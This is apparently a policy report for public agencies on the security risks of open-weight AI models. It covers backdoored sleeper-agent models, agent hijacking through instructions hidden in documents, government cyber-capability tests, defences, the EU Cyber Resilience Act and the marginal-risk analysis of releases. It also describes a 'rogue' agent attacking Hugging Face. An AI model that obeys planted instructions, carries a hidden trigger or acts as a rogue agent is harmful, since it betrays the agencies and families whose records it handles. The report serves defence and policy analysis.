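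A backdoor can also be added after a model's first release, because an adapted model may pass through several organisations before a ministry downloads it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these long supply chains make it easier for one party to add a backdoor and harder to establish who is responsible. Testing may not reveal the backdoor, because the ministry doesn't know what triggers it. Further safety training may not remove it either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

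**Instructions hidden in content.** An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching files or sending emails. The benefits agency might use one to read parents' letters and update their cases. An attacker could then send a birth certificate containing an instruction, in tiny white text, to email other families' records to an outside address. The model receives the agency's instructions and the certificate's text as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach it to ignore instructions in documents, but nothing in the way it processes those tokens guarantees that it will.

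The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, calls this agent hijacking, and lists emails, websites and code repositories among the places where attackers can put such instructions. Most agencies should worry about this risk before the other two, because an attacker can carry it out by sending a letter, without access to the model or its training data.

### The US government's tests of Chinese models

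CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tests leading Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. The American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss.

To test hijacking, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading US models. Some sent phishing emails, ran harmful programs or gave away passwords. In a separate test that used a common trick for getting around refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

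The hijacking result matters more to a public agency than the refusal result, because it measures whether outsiders could turn the agency's own service against it. Refusals matter mainly when users ask for harmful help, and a filter can partly make up for weak refusals.

These results warrant caution. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the department was promoting American models while testing their rivals. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI itself called the results preliminary and said its measurements had known limitations. The software developer Eric Hartford correctly objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or malicious code in DeepSeek's weights. The hijacking and refusal tests weren't designed to find any.

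These objections don't account for a twelvefold difference in hijacking. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's service, so the results are relevant to an agency that hosts the model itself. The results don't show how the model would perform behind the agency's filters and permissions. They are also more than a year old, and an agency choosing a model now needs tests of the model it is considering.

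CAISI has tested several newer models:

- **Kimi K2 Thinking.** CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A government should therefore test for political bias in every language it uses.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro.** In its 2026 evaluation, CAISI estimated that Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly eight months, a wider gap than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six.
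- **GLM-5.2.** To measure hijacking, CAISI started with 31 publicly known attacks. For each model, it picked the most effective one for each of four malicious tasks and three routes (emails, calendar events and documents), then tested it on new examples. This is more realistic than averaging all 31, because a real attacker would also use whatever works best.

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. The first of the two tests in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never gained full control of the software. The best models gained full control for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

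The second test used a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying in either test.

The testers switched off the American models' outside safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. The test is also of little use in judging whether Kimi K3 is safe for a ministry to use. It does show that attackers can download a model able to break into small, poorly defended networks once they have a foothold, so the ministry has reason to secure such networks whichever model it chooses.

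### Defences for a running service

No single defence covers all these risks. An agency should first secure the files it installs, then limit what the running service can do, and then prepare for failure.

The first step is to list every component and its version, including components inside other components. This inventory is often called a software bill of materials. For an AI service, it should also list the base model, any fine-tuned weights, the search model and the source of the training examples. With this list, an agency could have found its copies of Log4j in minutes. But an inventory can't reveal a flaw that nobody has reported. Before Freund's discovery, it would have shown the infected XZ Utils as the latest official version.

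Signed files let the agency check that nobody changed a download on the way. The developer's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The agency recalculates the fingerprint and uses the developer's public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed even a single weight, the check fails. A signature proves who approved a file, but not that the file is safe. Jia Tan, for example, signed the infected XZ releases. For code, the agency can also build the program from the public source and compare the result with the official release. This rarely works for models because their training is hard to repeat.

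The agency should run the model on an isolated machine that can reach only the systems it needs. Blocking outgoing connections would stop harmful code in a model file from contacting the attacker. It would also have stopped the usual Log4Shell attack, in which Log4j downloaded code from the attacker's server. However, the model still needs access to some case files, and an attacker may be able to misuse that access.

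Permissions limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. An agent that reads a parent's letter should be able to open only that family's file. It could draft an email but not send it, and a clerk should approve any change to a payment or bank account. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a hijacked model may ignore a written instruction not to send emails. The agent can still do harm within its permissions, for example by writing a misleading summary that leads the clerk to approve a false claim. A clerk who approves hundreds of drafts a day may also stop reading them carefully.

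Outside filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. One filter might look for instructions hidden in documents, and another might stop an answer that contains someone else's personal data. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can easily switch such filters off. That matters less for the agency's own service, because parents can't access its machines. But attackers can reword their instructions until they get through, or write them in a language the filter handles badly. A strict filter will also block honest parents.

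The agency should log each request, the documents the model read and every action it took, and keep the logs on a separate machine that the agent can't change. Logs help staff identify which families an attack affected and reverse false changes. They can't undo a leak, and they contain sensitive information that the agency must protect and eventually delete. Someone also has to review them. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he investigated a delay that most people would have ignored.

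Finally, the fallback model kept in case access to the main one is lost can also take over if someone finds a backdoor or serious weakness in the main model. For this purpose, it should come from a different model family, because models fine-tuned from the same base may share its hidden behaviour. Staff should also know how to handle claims without either model. Switching models won't help much if the problem is an agent with too many permissions, because attackers may be able to hijack the replacement too.

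### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers carry most of the duties. They must list their products' components, check outside components before using them and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. If a manufacturer finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. This could save the maintainers some work, although manufacturers will also send them more reports.

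The Act sets lighter obligations for open-source stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that provides lasting support for developing specific open-source software intended for commercial use. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, is a likely example. NIIS, which develops X-Road, could also qualify if businesses use its software commercially.

Stewards must have a written security policy that encourages developers to write secure code, report flaws and fix them. They must give regulators this policy on request and cooperate when asked to help reduce a risk. If a steward takes part in development and learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the software, it must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. It must also report serious attacks on the systems it provides for developers, such as the server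 that hosts the code.

Manufacturers' reporting duties under the Act start on 11 September 2026, while the article on stewards applies from 11 December 2027. Regulators can't fine stewards for breaking the rules. That spares charities from penalties they couldn't afford, but it leaves regulators with little power over a steward that ignores its duties.

Under the Act, only organisations can be stewards, so Lasse Collin wouldn't have been one. It puts no duties on individual volunteers who publish code without selling it, so a component like XZ Utils may have nobody with a legal duty to maintain it. A company that sells a product containing the component must deal with the component's flaws in that product. A ministry that downloads the component directly has no such supplier, so it has to follow security warnings and install fixes itself.

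## Judging the misuse risk of released weights

Attackers can download an open-weight model as easily as a ministry can, so governments also have to judge whether publishing weights does more harm than good. Ministries face this question when they want to share a model they have adapted, and regulators face it with every major release. The answer depends on how much more harm a release lets people do than they already could, which varies with the kind of misuse. Open image models have made it much easier to produce sexual images of real people. Open language models are making cyberattacks cheaper, although attackers have other sources of help, and there is only limited evidence on biological weapons.

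### Why released weights are hard to control

Nobody can recall published code or released model weights, and some organisations will probably run vulnerable copies of Log4j for years. But those organisations have a good reason to install the fix because they are themselves in danger, whereas someone who uses a model to attack others has no reason to swap it for a safer version.

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its filters for everyone at once, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that releases weights can do these things only for copies on its own machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

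People can train away a model's refusals with far less work than it took to build the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single skilled team can do this and publish the altered version for people who couldn't have made it themselves. Users can also remove the hidden marks that some developers add to identify AI-generated text and images. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, which makes its openness about these problems somewhat more credible.

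Some control over misuse remains after a model's weights are released. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies that host open models know which ones their customers use, so they could work with developers to look for misuse. This helps most with the largest models, because few criminals own the machines to run them. But an attacker can rent chips from an ordinary cloud company and install the model there, and smaller models run on a home computer.

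### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model's ability to do something harmful is not enough to show that releasing it is dangerous. A model may explain how a disease spreads, for example, but so does Wikipedia. They propose judging the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web search or other tools. Their method has six steps:

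1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily new defences could reduce the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Scam emails show why the third step matters. An open model can write convincing ones, but spam filters can catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote the text. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six were incomplete. Those six couldn't establish by themselves that open models increased the risk, though this didn't mean they were wrong.

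Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but a simple one captures the comparison. For each threat *i*, let *pᵢ* be the probability of harm over the next year if the developer releases the model, *qᵢ* the probability if it doesn't, and *Hᵢ* the size of the harm. Let *D* be the harm that defenders prevent because of the release. Then

marginal risk = sum over all threats of (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) × *Hᵢ* − *D*

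Suppose a ministry is considering whether to release a model that is good at programming. It worries about a major break-in at a public agency, which would cost $200 million, and a large fraud, which would cost $50 million. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | No comparable tool exists | People can already download a comparable model |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Probability rises from 10% to 16%, adding $12 million | Probability rises from 15% to 16%, adding $2 million |
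| Fraud | Probability rises from 30% to 38%, adding $4 million | Probability rises from 37% to 38%, adding $0.5 million |
| Harm that defenders prevent | $6 million | $3 million |
| Marginal risk | $10 million | −$0.5 million |

If no comparable tool exists, the release adds $10 million of expected harm. If people can already download a comparable older model, the release slightly reduces harm. Defenders still gain $3 million in that case because the older model's licence forbids commercial use, a restriction that security companies obey and attackers ignore.

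Such a result can also be fragile. In this example, if defenders prevented only $2 million of harm, the release would be slightly harmful again, and nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a percentage point. A better way to estimate *pᵢ* − *qᵢ* is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and without it, for example with only a web search. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define these studies as a way to measure a model's marginal contribution. But Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations don't systematically compare open models with existing tools.

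Marginal risk is also only part of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the added harm against benefits such as research and competition, and that it can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

A closed model is a weak baseline if its developer stops attackers from using it. The relevant measure is then how long open-weight models take to match its capabilities. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of this delay for cyberattacks. It tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the two open-weight models it considered most likely to lead.

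AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for people with technical training but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

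The other main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, the one used in the joint UK–US test of Kimi K3. Each model made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
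| Result on the 32-step attack | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of one 100-million-token attempt | About $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $1.19, compared with $85 |
| Average cost of a short task that both models always solved | $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

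AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI easily got past these refusals.

The short tasks provide better evidence than the simulated attack because there were many more of them, and GLM-5.2 matched the models that were four months older at all four levels of difficulty. In the simulated attack, AISI couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for a step or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated network also had no defenders.

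AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI used other hosts for the open models. The study covers only cyber capability, and AISI warns against applying its results to other risks. It also notes that there hadn't yet been time for the open models to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April.

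The gap also depends on the kind of task. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, a model released in January 2026, about two months after the closed models it was compared with. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

Open models have since improved quickly. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in the joint test. UK AISI and CAISI noted that four closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven out of ten attempts. In October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

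In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the results. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest test, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had.

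These results suggest that an ability Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners became available to anyone about five months later, though there were too few attempts to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. AISI thinks the gap of four to seven months has broadly held. If so, open models should soon be able to do what the best closed ones can do now. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects this to happen in 2027.

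### Evidence on biological weapons

The main argument that open models add little biological risk is that the information needed for a biological attack is already public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models didn't give people significantly better access to this information than the internet did. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

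Later models are better at the practical side. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested models on troubleshooting and on tacit knowledge, the know-how that experts rarely write down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already available to download, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

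The finding that gpt-oss-120b added little to what other open models could already do supports the case for release. But the same scores weaken the argument that models only repeat public information, because beginners can't easily look up how to troubleshoot. Answering questions is much easier than working with dangerous organisms, so the test doesn't show how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. The test is also more than a year old. Meta's more recent decision not to release Muse Spark, partly because of its biological and chemical capabilities, suggests that at least one developer takes the risk seriously.

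*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. A very rare disaster could be worth preventing even if it doesn't happen in the first few years. Still, the case for restricting open models because of biological risks currently rests on tests and expert judgement rather than known attacks.

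### Sexual images of real people and children

The harm from open image models is much better documented. People made fake sexual images with photo-editing software long before these models existed, and by 2020 users of a single Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless judged that open models added considerable risk. People had adapted them to depict particular individuals, and others with no technical skill could use the adapted versions. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, whereas companies that offer closed image models can at least block such requests.

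Kapoor and colleagues also cite a warning that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police. Even when an image doesn't show a real child, investigators may have to spend time finding that out.

These findings date from 2024, but small, old models are enough to cause the problem, and better safeguards in new models won't affect copies people already have. The most promising defences therefore target distribution. Sites that share models can remove those designed for abuse, and social networks can remove the images. StopNCII, a non-profit service, helps platforms find and take down known images. These measures don't work well in encrypted or anonymous channels.

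### Attacks in practice

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which an attacker had successfully used an open model to find software flaws automatically. They rated the added risk of that kind of attack as low, assuming defenders would continue to have better tools. Since then, attackers have started using AI for much more of their work.

*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. A month later, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop advanced malware.

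This is good evidence that attackers find such models useful, but weaker evidence about the risk of releasing weights. DeepSeek also sells cheap access to its own hosted service, which attackers could use even if the company kept its weights private. The increase in attacks may also have other causes, such as new political orders or more staff.

The NCSC reported on 24 November 2026, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets a model plan an attack, run hacking tools and try again when something fails. Security testers originally used these frameworks to check their clients' defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

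The NCSC says the frameworks have made attacks cheaper when "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies host. Attackers without open models could still have used these resellers, so not all of the rise in risk can count as marginal risk from released weights. However, nobody can switch off a downloaded model, whereas a company that discovers a reseller can close its accounts.

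The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness. The NCSC says that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the frameworks are so noisy that defenders can easily detect them, at least for now. A missing update or a forgotten password is more dangerous than before, because software can search for such weaknesses day and night at little cost.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that AI was uncovering many more software flaws, but they hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers mostly use AI to exploit old, unfixed weaknesses, as the NCSC's later account suggests.

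### How well the arguments for release hold up

Counting known cases of misuse will make closed models look worse, compared with open ones, than they are. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's misuse reports, describes a state-sponsored attacker who turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into an autonomous attack platform. Supporters of open release often point out that people misuse closed models too, and this case shows that closed models aren't automatically safe. But Anthropic knows about it because the company can see how customers use its models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring.

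This reply gets weaker as models become more capable, because developers restrict their most dangerous ones more tightly. An ordinary criminal could sign up for Claude Opus 4.6, but would have had to steal access to Mythos 5 or get it from someone who had it. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro may have been such a person's first practical chance to use a model that good.

Another reply is that open models also help defenders. A hospital or ministry can run one on its own network to look for weaknesses or investigate an attack, without sending confidential data to another company. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 helped to contain an attack on Hugging Face by a "rogue" agent running OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses the incident to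 argue that closed models aren't inherently safer.

One incident can't establish whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall. Defenders have the advantage of full access to their own systems, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Some also get the best closed models months before attackers get comparable open ones, as the partners in Project Glasswing did. Open weights add relatively little for these defenders, but more for organisations that can't get or afford the closed models, including foreign agencies that an export order could cut off.

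But defenders still have to fix the weaknesses they find without interrupting a public service, while an attacker can use a flaw immediately and doesn't care if something breaks. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* explains that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. Defenders could gain more later if they automate repairs, so rising capability doesn't necessarily weaken this reply, but it does put organisations that are slow to install fixes at greater risk.

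The third common reply is that most harms have other bottlenecks. A fraudster still needs a way to collect the money, and someone planning a biological attack still needs materials and practical skill. This is probably the best reason to doubt predictions that a new model will immediately cause a disaster. The argument remains fairly strong for biology, where much of the work is physical.

It is weakening in cybersecurity, where skill was one of the main bottlenecks. An agent can carry out many of the steps of an attack itself, whereas a model that only explains the attack leaves them to the user. A successful attack costs $42, so an attacker can also afford many failures. Large-scale theft still requires a way into the network, which the UK tests gave the model at the start, but the frameworks the NCSC describes automate much of the search for an entry point.

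### Whether small steps can add up to a large risk

Each release in a long series can pass a marginal test while the series as a whole creates a risk nobody would have accepted at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog slowly. Suppose the probability of a major break-in in the earlier example starts at 10 percent and each new model raises it by one percentage point. Each release adds $2 million a year of expected harm, which a ministry might consider acceptable. After ten releases, the probability is 20 percent and the added harm is $20 million a year. No single test would show the total increase if each one used the previous model as its baseline.

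Developers can also use each other's releases as excuses. Moonshot can defend releasing Kimi by pointing out that Z.AI's GLM is already available, and Z.AI can later defend a new GLM release by pointing to Kimi. Each may be right about its own decision, because withholding one model does little good if a rival has released something similar.

Testing only how much harm a new release adds can be misleading, as open image models show. A developer releasing another image model today might correctly find that it adds little abuse, since people can already use older models. The total harm would still be large, and the new model would pass the test partly because earlier releases had done so much damage.

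One remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the tools available now. Another is to set a limit on total risk and, as the 2025 report suggests, measure marginal risk against it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly check whether a series of releases has changed what is safe to publish. They would also adjust the limit according to how well society can withstand the harm. For example, the same model could be safer to release if hospitals were better defended.

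But a fixed starting point can lead to the opposite mistake. A regulator that compared every model with the tools of 2023 might block one that adds nothing to what attackers can already download. This would deprive defenders of a useful tool without hindering attackers. The marginal test is therefore better for deciding whether to release a particular model, as long as the developer checks what is available to attackers. Governments should track the total risk, because they can coordinate limits across developers and pay for better defences.

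## Deciding what to release and with what safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to assess the risks beforehand. It should decide which attackers it is worried about, test how much the model could help them, have experts train a copy to be as dangerous as possible, and compare that copy with what people can already download. The results should determine whether it releases the weights to everyone, releases them only to approved users, delays release, or keeps them private. Removing dangerous material from the training data looks like the most durable safeguard, but researchers disagree about how durable it is.

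Few public bodies need the full process. A ministry that fine-tunes a small public model to write benefit letters gives attackers almost nothing they can't already get. It can publish the model once it has checked that the model still refuses harmful requests and doesn't repeat personal details from the letters it was trained on. The full process is for companies, universities and state-funded projects whose models come close to the best available in a dangerous field. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to such models for this reason.

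### Naming the threats

Developers need to decide what kind of attacker they are concerned about before they can test whether a model would help one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. A biology student working alone for a month calls for a different test from a state laboratory working for years. Writing this down in advance also makes it harder to dismiss a worrying result by deciding afterwards that no realistic attacker could use it. Medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial for much the same reason.

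With open weights, attackers can also use one another's work. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release. Developers should therefore assume that even the least skilled attackers will have a copy that never refuses.

### Training a copy to do its worst

Many developers test how often their model refuses harmful requests. These tests are a poor measure of how safe an open-weight model is, because attackers can modify the model after its release. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing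 budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

The team first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it did as well as before on general tests. The team then trained specialised versions for biology and for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web while working on specialist questions, and to find mistakes that another model had planted in laboratory procedures. The team trained the hacking version on 264 competition puzzles that require breaking into a program or decoding a file to find hidden text.

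For comparison, the team used three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The specially trained versions of gpt-oss did as follows:

| Test | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
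|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that experts rarely write down | About the same as Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Clearly better than all three | Lower |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | No comparison | Lower |
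| Attacks on simulated networks | No comparison | Both scored zero without hints |

Even after targeted training, the model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a web browser. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but wouldn't greatly advance what models could do, and it published the weights.

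The comparison was uneven because OpenAI gave the special training only to its own model, gpt-oss. The other open-weight models would probably have scored higher with the same training, so gpt-oss's lead over them looks larger than it was. Correcting for this would strengthen the case for release.

Other weaknesses in the study could have hidden real danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also didn't retrain the model on the biology documents OpenAI had left out of its original training, as a determined attacker might. Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack.

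Attackers can also keep trying. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker looking for flaws in published code could make that many attempts unnoticed, but one trying to break into a live system would risk detection. A test should therefore allow as many attempts as the kind of attacker it is meant to represent could realistically make.

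The gpt-oss hacking results are now badly out of date. Open-weight models once scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks but have since completed whole attacks on the UK's simulated networks, so developers can't use the earlier results to justify a release today. Few developers seem to have run their own tests. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, and only OpenAI's reported a test of this kind. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests.

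*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer should therefore publish what its experts tried, how much they spent and what they left out, as OpenAI largely did. A university that can't afford a thorough test could ask a government institute to run it. The university should give the testers the model's weights, since a hosted service wouldn't let them make all the changes an attacker could.

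The developer can then estimate the marginal risk by comparing the altered copy with tools attackers already have. Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering the total risk from successive releases.

### Filtering the training data

Unlike outside filters, safeguards built into a model's weights are distributed with the model. The most promising of these is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which the developer has to decide to do before training begins.

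In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They listed terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could have harmful uses, and flagged any training document containing at least two of them. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. A less strict version used a small model to identify and keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage of training.

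The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $8,000 at October 2026 rental prices. The Swiss model Apertus was trained on about 27 times as much text. If the cost grows in proportion, filtering that much text would cost a little over $200,000, which a national project could afford.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about potentially dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance to this training after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't weaken the filter's effect, but it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added to another model after training. This matters to public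 bodies because they mostly fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

But 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle. The researchers' own attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. They suggest that good training data may be harder to get than computing power, and note that the datasets and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models hadn't learned the dangerous information, but they could still answer questions about it well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made them much worse at using such passages. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

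Later work has cast doubt on how long the protection from filtering lasts. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, report that a change to the model that takes few resources can remove much of the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance*. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models that work with protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data weakened the models in that area, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. This took more computation for larger models.

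Removing only some of the dangerous material from training data may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general behaviour such as abusive language. Hacking is the field where open-weight models have recently become most dangerous, but Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering could work there, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

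### Unlearning and tamper resistance

A developer with a finished model can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. The knowledge usually remains in the model but is hidden. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading unlearning methods.

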